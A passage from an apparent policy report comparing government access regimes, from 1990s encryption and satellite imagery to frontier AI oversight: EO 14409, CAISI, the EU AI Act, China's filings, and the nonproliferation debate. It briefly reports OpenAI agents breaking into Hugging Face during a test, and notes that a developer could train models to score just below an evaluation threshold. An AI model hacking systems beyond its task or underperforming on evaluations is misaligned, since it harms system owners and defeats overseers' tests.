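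Splitting each key between two organisations would reduce this risk but at least double the cost of keeping the keys, and someone would still have to put the parts together quickly. The key holders would also have to recognise genuine requests from more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies, as well as foreign ones, with little time to check suspicious requests.

Key recovery also took away a protection for past calls. Two telephones can create a new key for each call and destroy it afterwards, so nobody can later steal the key and decode the call. If officials must be able to decode old calls, somebody has to store the keys. Abelson and colleagues added that businesses had little use for recovering the keys to calls. A company might want to recover a stored file after losing its key, but if a call fails, the callers can just start another.

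These arguments were based on how key recovery systems are designed, and in 1997 the authors could not point to a large system from which criminals had stolen keys. They could cite the flaws in Clipper, which they attributed to the difficulty of the task, since the NSA had some of the best cryptographers in the world. A second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), claimed that nobody had seriously challenged the main finding.

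The government's bargaining position also weakened in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Permission to export 56-bit products was no longer much of a reward for companies. In September the government dropped its demand for a "spare key" in some products and made it easier to sell encryption to foreign customers in medicine, finance and electronic commerce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Loosen Encryption Restrictions* (1998).

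### Bernstein and the question of free speech

Meanwhile, the controls were being challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he would need an export licence for the program's source code, the academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and in 1996 the trial judge ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

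In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with Daniel Bernstein by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly. The majority replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas as economists use graphs. A computer cannot run the code until another program has translated it.

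The panel then held that the licensing procedure was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and the rules did not allow applicants to challenge a refusal in court.

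The *Bernstein* opinion is no longer law, though supporters of open software often cite it as if it had settled the matter. The court withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, the appeals court sent the case back, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he lacked standing to challenge the new rules. Another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

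### What the government kept in 2000

On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) published *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers almost everywhere. Seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits. In October, a second rule with the same title eased restrictions further for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

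The government kept some access to information, because many products still had to pass a technical review before sale and companies had to report some exports afterwards. An exporter could generally ship to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a complete application unless the bureau objected. Companies still needed a licence to sell many of the stronger products to foreign governments. People who made source code freely available only had to send the bureau a copy or the internet address by the time they published it, which the bureau estimated would take five minutes.

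Officials could therefore learn how a product worked, but this did not give them the access to messages that key recovery would have provided, because a good cipher remains secure even if an opponent knows its design. The review was much easier to sustain than key recovery, however, because it cost companies little and gave customers no reason to prefer a foreign product.

### Costs that appeared later

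The 1990s export limits were still causing security problems in 2015. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a cipher that both support. Manufacturers had included weak "export-grade" ciphers so they could sell the same software abroad, and many websites still accepted these ciphers long after the law changed.

In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, changed the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit RSA key, which is weak because RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys described above. Faulty browsers accepted it even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power and then read or alter the traffic. In the first count, more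 than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's public website.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited weak export-grade settings in another method of agreeing on keys, and this time the flaw was in the protocol, not just in particular browsers. Most of the vulnerable websites used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

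Export controls were only partly to blame. Programmers had 15 years to remove the old options and didn't, and FREAK also depended on a separate browser bug. But the weak ciphers existed because the law had rewarded companies for including them, and eventually they endangered Americans as well as foreigners.

The best-known later case on the access side involves the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 law that requires US telephone carriers to build networks on which lawful wiretaps can be carried out. In October 2024, press reports said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several large carriers and might have reached the systems that handled wiretap requests. The FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA confirmed in November that the intruders had copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. In December, CISA advised senior officials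 and politicians to use end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable even to the carrier.

This fits Abelson and colleagues' prediction about new targets, since a foreign intelligence service could learn from surveillance records which of its agents the FBI was watching. It is weaker evidence that the wiretap law caused the intrusion. The hackers seem to have used ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords and out-of-date equipment, and they also took call records that carriers keep for their own purposes. A full comparison would also have to include the benefits of lawful wiretaps, in cases solved or attacks prevented.

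### Satellite imagery

The US government mostly bought its access to commercial satellite imagery. France had sold satellite images since 1986, and in 1992 Russia began selling sharper ones that showed details about two metres across. Congress responded with the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, which made it easier for US companies to launch imaging satellites. The Act required these companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department, operate in a way that protected national security, and tell officials about their satellites' orbits and capabilities.

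A 1994 presidential directive set out the conditions a satellite imaging licence could carry. The government could order a company to stop taking or distributing images of an area during a crisis, which is usually called shutter control. The company also had to keep a record of what its satellites had been told to photograph, show it to officials, and use a data format that let the government read the images while others could not. These conditions limited proliferation and gave the government both information access and use access.

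The US government first had a serious reason to use shutter control in October 2001, when the United States attacked Afghanistan. Ikonos, a satellite owned by the US company Space Imaging, could show details about one metre across and was the sharpest commercial satellite in service. The government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the area instead of issuing a shutter control order. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency paid about $1.9 million a month for these rights, and for about two months journalists and aid organisations could not buy the images.

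Critics called this "checkbook shutter control". It was quick, gave the agency extra pictures that were easier to share with allies than secret ones, and avoided a lawsuit from news organisations, which might well have argued that an order violated the First Amendment. It was practical only because there was a single company to pay. The price would be much higher today, because many operators in several countries photograph the same places every day.

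After 2001 the government became the industry's most important customer. A 2003 policy directed agencies to rely on US commercial satellites as far as practicable, and in 2010 two companies won contracts worth up to $7.3 billion over ten years. This money helped pay for better satellites, whose images the companies could also sell to others. By buying access, the government therefore increased the supply of images to everyone, including people it might have preferred to exclude.

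Restrictions caused trouble when foreign companies could sell the same thing. A 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, barred US companies from selling images of Israel that were more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials set the limit at two metres. A French satellite launched in 2011 offered images with half-metre detail, but the US government kept its two-metre limit until 2020, when it lowered it to 0.4 metres. The law had the right test, but officials were slow to check whether the facts had changed, so for several years the limit mainly sent customers to a French company.

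The 2020 licensing rule applies the same idea to satellites in general. It sorts them into three tiers by comparing their images with what others already sell.

| Tier | Who else sells substantially the same images? | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers without a US licence, such as foreign companies | Basic conditions only, with no shutter control |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Shutter control possible |
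| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control possible, plus temporary conditions for up to three years |

The time limit in the third tier matters most. The government can delay a new capability while it adapts, but the special conditions then expire even if no foreign company has caught up. This resembles the National Research Council's case for using controls to buy time, except that the 2020 rule sets the end date in advance.

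### How closely AI resembles these cases

AI shares some features with both technologies, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the developer has published the model's weights.

| | Encryption software | Commercial satellites | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy the technology? | Yes | No, they can only copy images | Yes if they have the weights, otherwise only the outputs |
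| What does a new supplier need? | A few skilled programmers and ordinary computers | Satellites, rockets and ground stations | Large numbers of advanced chips and skilled staff |
| Can the supplier cut off a customer? | Rarely | Yes | Yes for hosted models, no for downloaded weights |
| Who leads? | The NSA at first, with private experts catching up | The government's secret satellites were better | Private companies |

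As with PGP, a control on an open-weight model can only work before publication. The panel in *Bernstein* rejected this kind of control, but its reasoning applies only partly to weights. The panel relied on people's ability to read source code, but nobody can in the same way learn a method by reading billions of numbers. A court could protect a researcher's training code and papers while allowing a licence requirement for the weights.

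Encryption is a poor guide to whether a government can slow the development of new frontier models. A single student wrote the encryption program Snuffle, whereas training a frontier model requires a large supply of advanced chips, which few companies make. Governments can therefore use chip controls to delay new models, an option they never had with encryption. This advantage shrinks once a model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

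Hosted models are more like satellites, because the company keeps the machine and can cut off a customer. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended Ukraine's access to a US government system that provided commercial satellite images, and it would be technically easy to suspend access to a hosted model in a similar way. But customers who cannot rely on a US supplier have a reason to look for another, as the case of the Israeli images shows.

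A common reply to the encryption analogy is that encryption protects its user, while a frontier model can also attack. A strong cipher can hide a criminal's plan, but the criminal still has to carry it out, whereas a model that finds software flaws may help the criminal break into hospital computers that were previously too difficult. This is a good reason to restrict some models more than was sensible for encryption. Restrictions could still weaken defenses, as export-grade ciphers did, because the hospital might need the same model to find and repair the flaws first. The reply therefore supports giving defenders the model shortly before the public more than it supports a permanent limit that also shuts out defenders.

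The warning about key recovery also applies to some kinds of government access more than others. Clipper would have let officials read what users said, but officials can test a model without reading customers' conversations. If they test it through the developer's own service, they also don't need a copy of the weights, which would be another target for thieves. A permanent channel into customers' conversations or a database of the weaknesses that testers found would be a target too. A contract that lets the government use a model carries less of this risk if the company continues to run the model, and this form of access also worked best with satellites.

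When the government began negotiating over encryption and satellite imagery, it had its own experts and better technology, so it could judge a commercial product against what the NSA or its own satellites could do. With frontier models, it depends on private companies for the technology. It therefore has more to gain from access than it did in either earlier case, and more to lose if a company refuses.

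The satellite rule of 2020 would also be harder to adapt to AI than it looks. Officials can compare two satellites partly by the size of the smallest detail each can show, but they have no such measure for AI models. A foreign model that matches a US one on a published test may still be much worse at breaking into a network. An AI rule that ended restrictions once a foreign equivalent was available would need someone to decide, perhaps every few months, what counts as equivalent.

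## Legal texts: how governments gained access to frontier model information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the government could get the steel, aircraft parts and other goods it needed from private companies. The Act lets the President require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. It also lets him demand information, a power President Biden used in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their models.

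An agency gets priority over other customers by placing a "rated" order. The supplier must accept the order and fill it before unrated ones, even those placed earlier. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. BIS, which runs the system for most industrial goods, lets a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale.

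These exceptions are hard to apply to AI. A developer could argue that its limits on use are among its usual terms, or that a model without safeguards is a product it has never supplied. The government could reply that the product is the model itself, which the developer already sells. The Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026, but that did not settle either question.

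Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress added in 2003 that he may collect information for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. Such studies usually cover routine matters. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Defense Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry, Newsroom America reported.

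Section 705 also gives companies some protection. Officials must define the purpose of an inquiry and check that no other agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish what it submits unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Refusing to answer carries the same penalty as refusing a rated order. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the risk of prison is probably the greater deterrent.

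Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times and let it lapse for part of late 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* that President Trump invoked the Act for oil production on 22 October, so Congress had presumably renewed it again. The text of section 705 keeps that section in force for two years after the rest of the Act lapses.

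### The reporting duty of October 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect regular reports from companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models. Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training, the order set a provisional test based on computing power. A company had to report a model if training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

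The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because biological models are much smaller than chatbots and could be dangerous at a smaller scale. 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed would pass that threshold of 10^23 operations in about three days.

The order required a company to tell the government what models it was training or planned to train, how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model weights, and how it guarded them. The company also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on these tests, the order named the most important subjects, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

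Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Such a cluster could train a reportable model in about a month, so officials would have known where the next reportable models might come from even if a developer reported nothing.

The Commerce Department began demanding reports in early 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent schedule. Each quarter, companies would say whether they had passed a threshold or expected to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. BIS thought at most 15 companies would have to report.

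BIS never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which also revoked many of President Biden's other orders.

The revocation also ended a legal dispute before any court had settled it. Critics thought the government was stretching a law about military supplies to cover the safety tests of commercial chatbots. The government's best answer was that it could hardly judge whether the armed forces could rely on the AI industry without knowing what the industry was building and whether a foreign spy could steal it. That is a good justification for asking about security and computing clusters, but a weaker one for a standing duty to report every test of a model's behaviour, which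 looks more like product regulation than a study of industry. Trump revoked only the order, so any president can still try to use section 705 this way.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to give the government their models, but they may refuse. Biden's earlier order asked only for reports, which were mandatory. Nearly all of the new order's provisions on frontier models are in Section 3.

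Section 3(a) gives the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities, in consultation with other offices. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify a numerical threshold or describe the tests. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

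The test concerns only cyber capability, so unlike the 2023 order, it would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into networks.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA director runs an intelligence agency, whereas NIST, which has only a consulting role, is a civilian body. The NSA is a sensible choice if the only concern is expertise, because few other agencies know as much about attacking and defending networks. But the NSA also collects software flaws for spying, so it might want to keep a flaw that the model finds secret, while CISA would want the manufacturer to repair it.

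Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get the model. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the total delay before general release could be much longer than a month.

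The developer and the government then choose the partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no rule for who decides if they disagree. A bank or security company that gets the model early can find its own weaknesses before criminals do. The choice also affects competition, because those companies get a useful product before their rivals.

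The order makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the rules to the framework. Under Section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or on other law, such as the statute that makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract hackers. Cryptographers raised the same objection to stores of encryption keys in the 1990s.

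Section 3(c) rules out a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security argues that the President could not have created one anyway, because the order cites no statute that would support it and courts would quickly block the attempt. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3; section 5(a) preserves their existing legal powers, including export controls. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the government is building what a mandatory system would need most, a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

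Section 2 tells CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check reported software flaws and coordinate fixes. Three days later, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

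The White House had shelved an earlier version of the order in late May, and accounts of that version conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology blog, described a mandatory 90-day government review, which the administration then dropped. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the shelved draft nearly identical to the order Trump signed. The two accounts may describe different drafts. If the 90-day version existed, the administration made the review voluntary and shortened it to 30 days.

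### The framework nobody outside has read

A White House official told Axios that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group of companies, which could not scan or photograph it. Even those that attended are therefore working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

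Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who were briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

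The framework leaves out open models. This is understandable, since officials can download published weights like anyone else, but they get them no earlier than criminals and foreign governments do. The government therefore gets a head start only on models whose developers can still cut off a dangerous customer.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix what testers find, and officials learn little about models still in training or used only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios.

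Smaller companies complain that they can't plan for rules they haven't read. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that these companies did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or who the partners were. Semafor noted in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that such a company would have to decide, without having been briefed, whether to opt in. The harm may be modest for now, because Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, but it will grow if those companies catch up.

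In October, while the framework was still unpublished, two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much influence industry had had on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Conner noted a week later that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a lot to Britain, whose institute tests US models before release. The administration met AI companies again on 3 December, but the milestones it announced concerned a different document, the accord that six of the companies had signed in September.

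### Contesting a secret threshold

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported the complaint that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge a secret threshold. A developer whose model the NSA designates may be unable to show that the test was badly designed, or to find out whether a rival's similar model passed. Researchers can't check the test for errors either. The 1999 panel in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules partly because officials could refuse a licence without applying any specific test, whereas the AI framework has a test that the people it affects may not see.

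The administration has said little in public about its reasons. The official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is a better argument for withholding the benchmark. A realistic test of cyber capability may use unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses itself, so publishing it could help attackers. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, after which a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it without making the model less capable in practice.

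These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the pass mark. They are much weaker grounds for hiding who reviews a model, how long they have, how partners are chosen or how a company can object, because an attacker would learn nothing useful from those details. The government could publish the procedure and keep the tests secret. It could also let outside experts with security clearances examine the tests, much as the National Research Council's committee examined encryption policy in the 1990s.

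The order lets a designated company decline to take part, but refusal has consequences, so the company may still have something to contest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the scheme became compulsory pre-approval within weeks, citing the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that June. The Center for American Progress, whose politics are very different, agrees and wants Congress to give presidents an explicit but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Companies would lose the formal freedom to refuse but could challenge restrictions in court, which might be a good exchange if that freedom is already mostly theoretical.

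### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. (Trump ordered agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, for instance to make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check the team, and an independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes sure managers act on them.

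The accord gives the government no access to models or test results, and the auditors report to the company. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they would set minimum standards and aim to have the board committee meet.

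Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal means of enforcement, but it could still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might also look into a company that advertised an audit it never had. The commission is already investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expect it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. So one US agency is probably getting compulsory access to information about frontier AI under consumer protection law.

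### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Before Executive Order 14409, the US government was already testing models through a small centre inside NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its job is to be industry's main government contact for testing and to evaluate models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models.

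CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, so its access rests on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. These let NIST receive major new models before and after release but did not require it to publish its findings, the Congressional Research Service notes. Tech Jacks Solutions counted five companies with agreements by May 2026. The agreements remained in place after Executive Order 14110 was revoked, which ended the compulsory reports that depended on it.

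Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. The agreement was vague about which models would be tested, how early and with what kind of access. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of the companies had not yet let the institute test new models before release. Access later improved, and the institute signed memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others.

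A company that cooperates gets free testing by specialists, some of whom know classified facts about weapons that its own staff can't see, and a good relationship with a government that may later regulate it. The institute has to stay useful and discreet, because a company that disliked its conduct could stop sending models. This probably makes the institute more cautious about publishing embarrassing results than a regulator would be.

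### Binding powers in the European Union

The EU has the strongest legal claim to information from frontier developers, at least on paper. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold the US set in 2023. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due while training is still under way. It must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

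These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It would normally start with a request for information under Article 91, which must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fine. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 after consulting a board of national representatives. It can ask for source code and for access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or other technical means.

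Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for refusing access or giving misleading answers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

A European company that receives an unreasonable request therefore knows which rule it rests on and can challenge the request in court, which is what critics of the US framework want. However, the Act does not guarantee officials any time with a model before its release, and a dispute over documents could easily outlast the model's time at the frontier. The Act also excludes military and national security uses. Officials can examine a model to check whether it is safe and lawful, but member states' armed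 forces get no right to use it.

### Filing before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under them, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the regulator reviews and tests a chatbot before it launches. By the end of 2024 it had accepted filings for 302 services.

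Inspectors can ask a company where its training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and the company must help them. If the company refuses to correct a violation, the regulator can suspend the service, and other laws add fines.

The technical standard for the assessment requires a company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks concerns political content, such as calls to overthrow the state or damage national unity. Others include discrimination and privacy violations. The standard covers attacks on computer networks much less, so Chinese officials learn in detail what a model will tell the public but less about how it could help a hacker.

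The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes China's rules as a registration process that turned into a licensing regime, and warns that vetting by the US government could do the same. The comparison is a useful warning, because officials who can keep a company from reaching its customers can ask it for favours. But Chinese law requires approval before a company can serve the public, while US law currently does not. The Chinese measures also apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company develops and uses only internally.

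### Reporting to US states

Some US states now require reports that the federal government stopped requiring in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety policies and a report on each model when they release it.

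Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and imminent dangers to life to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Few other rules require companies to regularly inform a government about unreleased models. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

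New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) picks out Illinois rules on a different subject, employers' use of AI in recruitment.

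State emergency managers and financial regulators are odd recipients for this information because they lack the classified knowledge of weapons needed to judge a report and do not test models themselves. The laws may not last, because Trump has tried to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

### The schemes compared

Companies face the heaviest penalties where officials mostly examine documents or models already on sale. They face no penalties under the US and British schemes in which officials run unreleased models. China is the main exception, because companies there must undergo review before launching a public service.

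| Scheme | What is seen | By whom | Before or after release | Voluntary or binding | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Records, reports and testimony | Any agency the President chooses | Either | Binding when used; no standing duty for AI since January 2025 | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model | NSA, CISA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Voluntary | None in the order |
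| CAISI agreements | The model | Testers at the Commerce Department | Both | Voluntary | None |
| White House accord | Audits of internal controls | Company boards and private auditors, not officials | Both | Voluntary | None |
| UK AISI agreements | The model | The institute's testers | Both | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | Documents, the model and source code | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | Mostly after | Binding | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
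| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment, algorithm filing, details of training data | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Before public launch, with later inspections | Binding | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| California's frontier AI act | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Both | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation |
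| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports and safety policies | Department of Financial Services | Mostly after | Binding | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

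## Theoretical arguments: which approach makes a country safer

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has co-written a leading case for each approach. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) called for the US government and its allies to test the most advanced private models and build defences with them. Three months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. The two positions are compatible, since the 2024 paper also opposed publishing the weights of frontier models that had not been independently tested, and the 2025 paper also called for compulsory government tests. Most of the disagreement comes from critics of each approach.

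### Fewer holders, fewer attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should restrict access to models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. They reason that some people would kill on a large scale if they could, that threats of retaliation won't reliably stop them, and that AI can supply the skills they lack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, despite limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. A capable model might have made the attack far worse. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that attack is easier than defence where the stakes are highest. A vaccine takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Operators of power and water systems may leave known flaws open for years because they cannot shut the plant down or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

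They don't apply this to every dual-use technology. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, they would let it spread freely. If it favours attackers but can do only local harm, they consider restrictions debatable.

The number of holders matters for accidents too, because one careless person could release an AI agent without safeguards. Suppose each holder of a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. With 1,000 holders, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Nobody knows the real chances, and five reckless holders could be worse than fifty careful ones, but the risk grows quickly if access is open to all.

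Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and built-in software that disables a chip if someone moves it to the wrong country. Companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues think stopping those services would take years of extreme effort. Companies would also train models to refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are, so that a virologist could get answers that an anonymous user could not.

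Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the premises but rejects nonproliferation as the remedy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she points out that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Chip controls might limit how many companies can train the best model, which may take hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help make a known pathogen. To keep that ability scarce, a government would have to monitor more people and smaller machines every year.

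Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and every landowner came under suspicion. She thinks limits can provide only an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She supports keeping the newest models private for a while if governments use the time to prepare hospitals, power companies and disease monitoring. She admits that the buffer could be too short, especially if several new dangers arrived at once.

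This objection is strong against permanent limits but weak against short delays, which Toner herself wants. Its strength depends on how fast costs fall. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If the interval were ten years, Hendrycks and colleagues would have a much better case.

### The case for resilience

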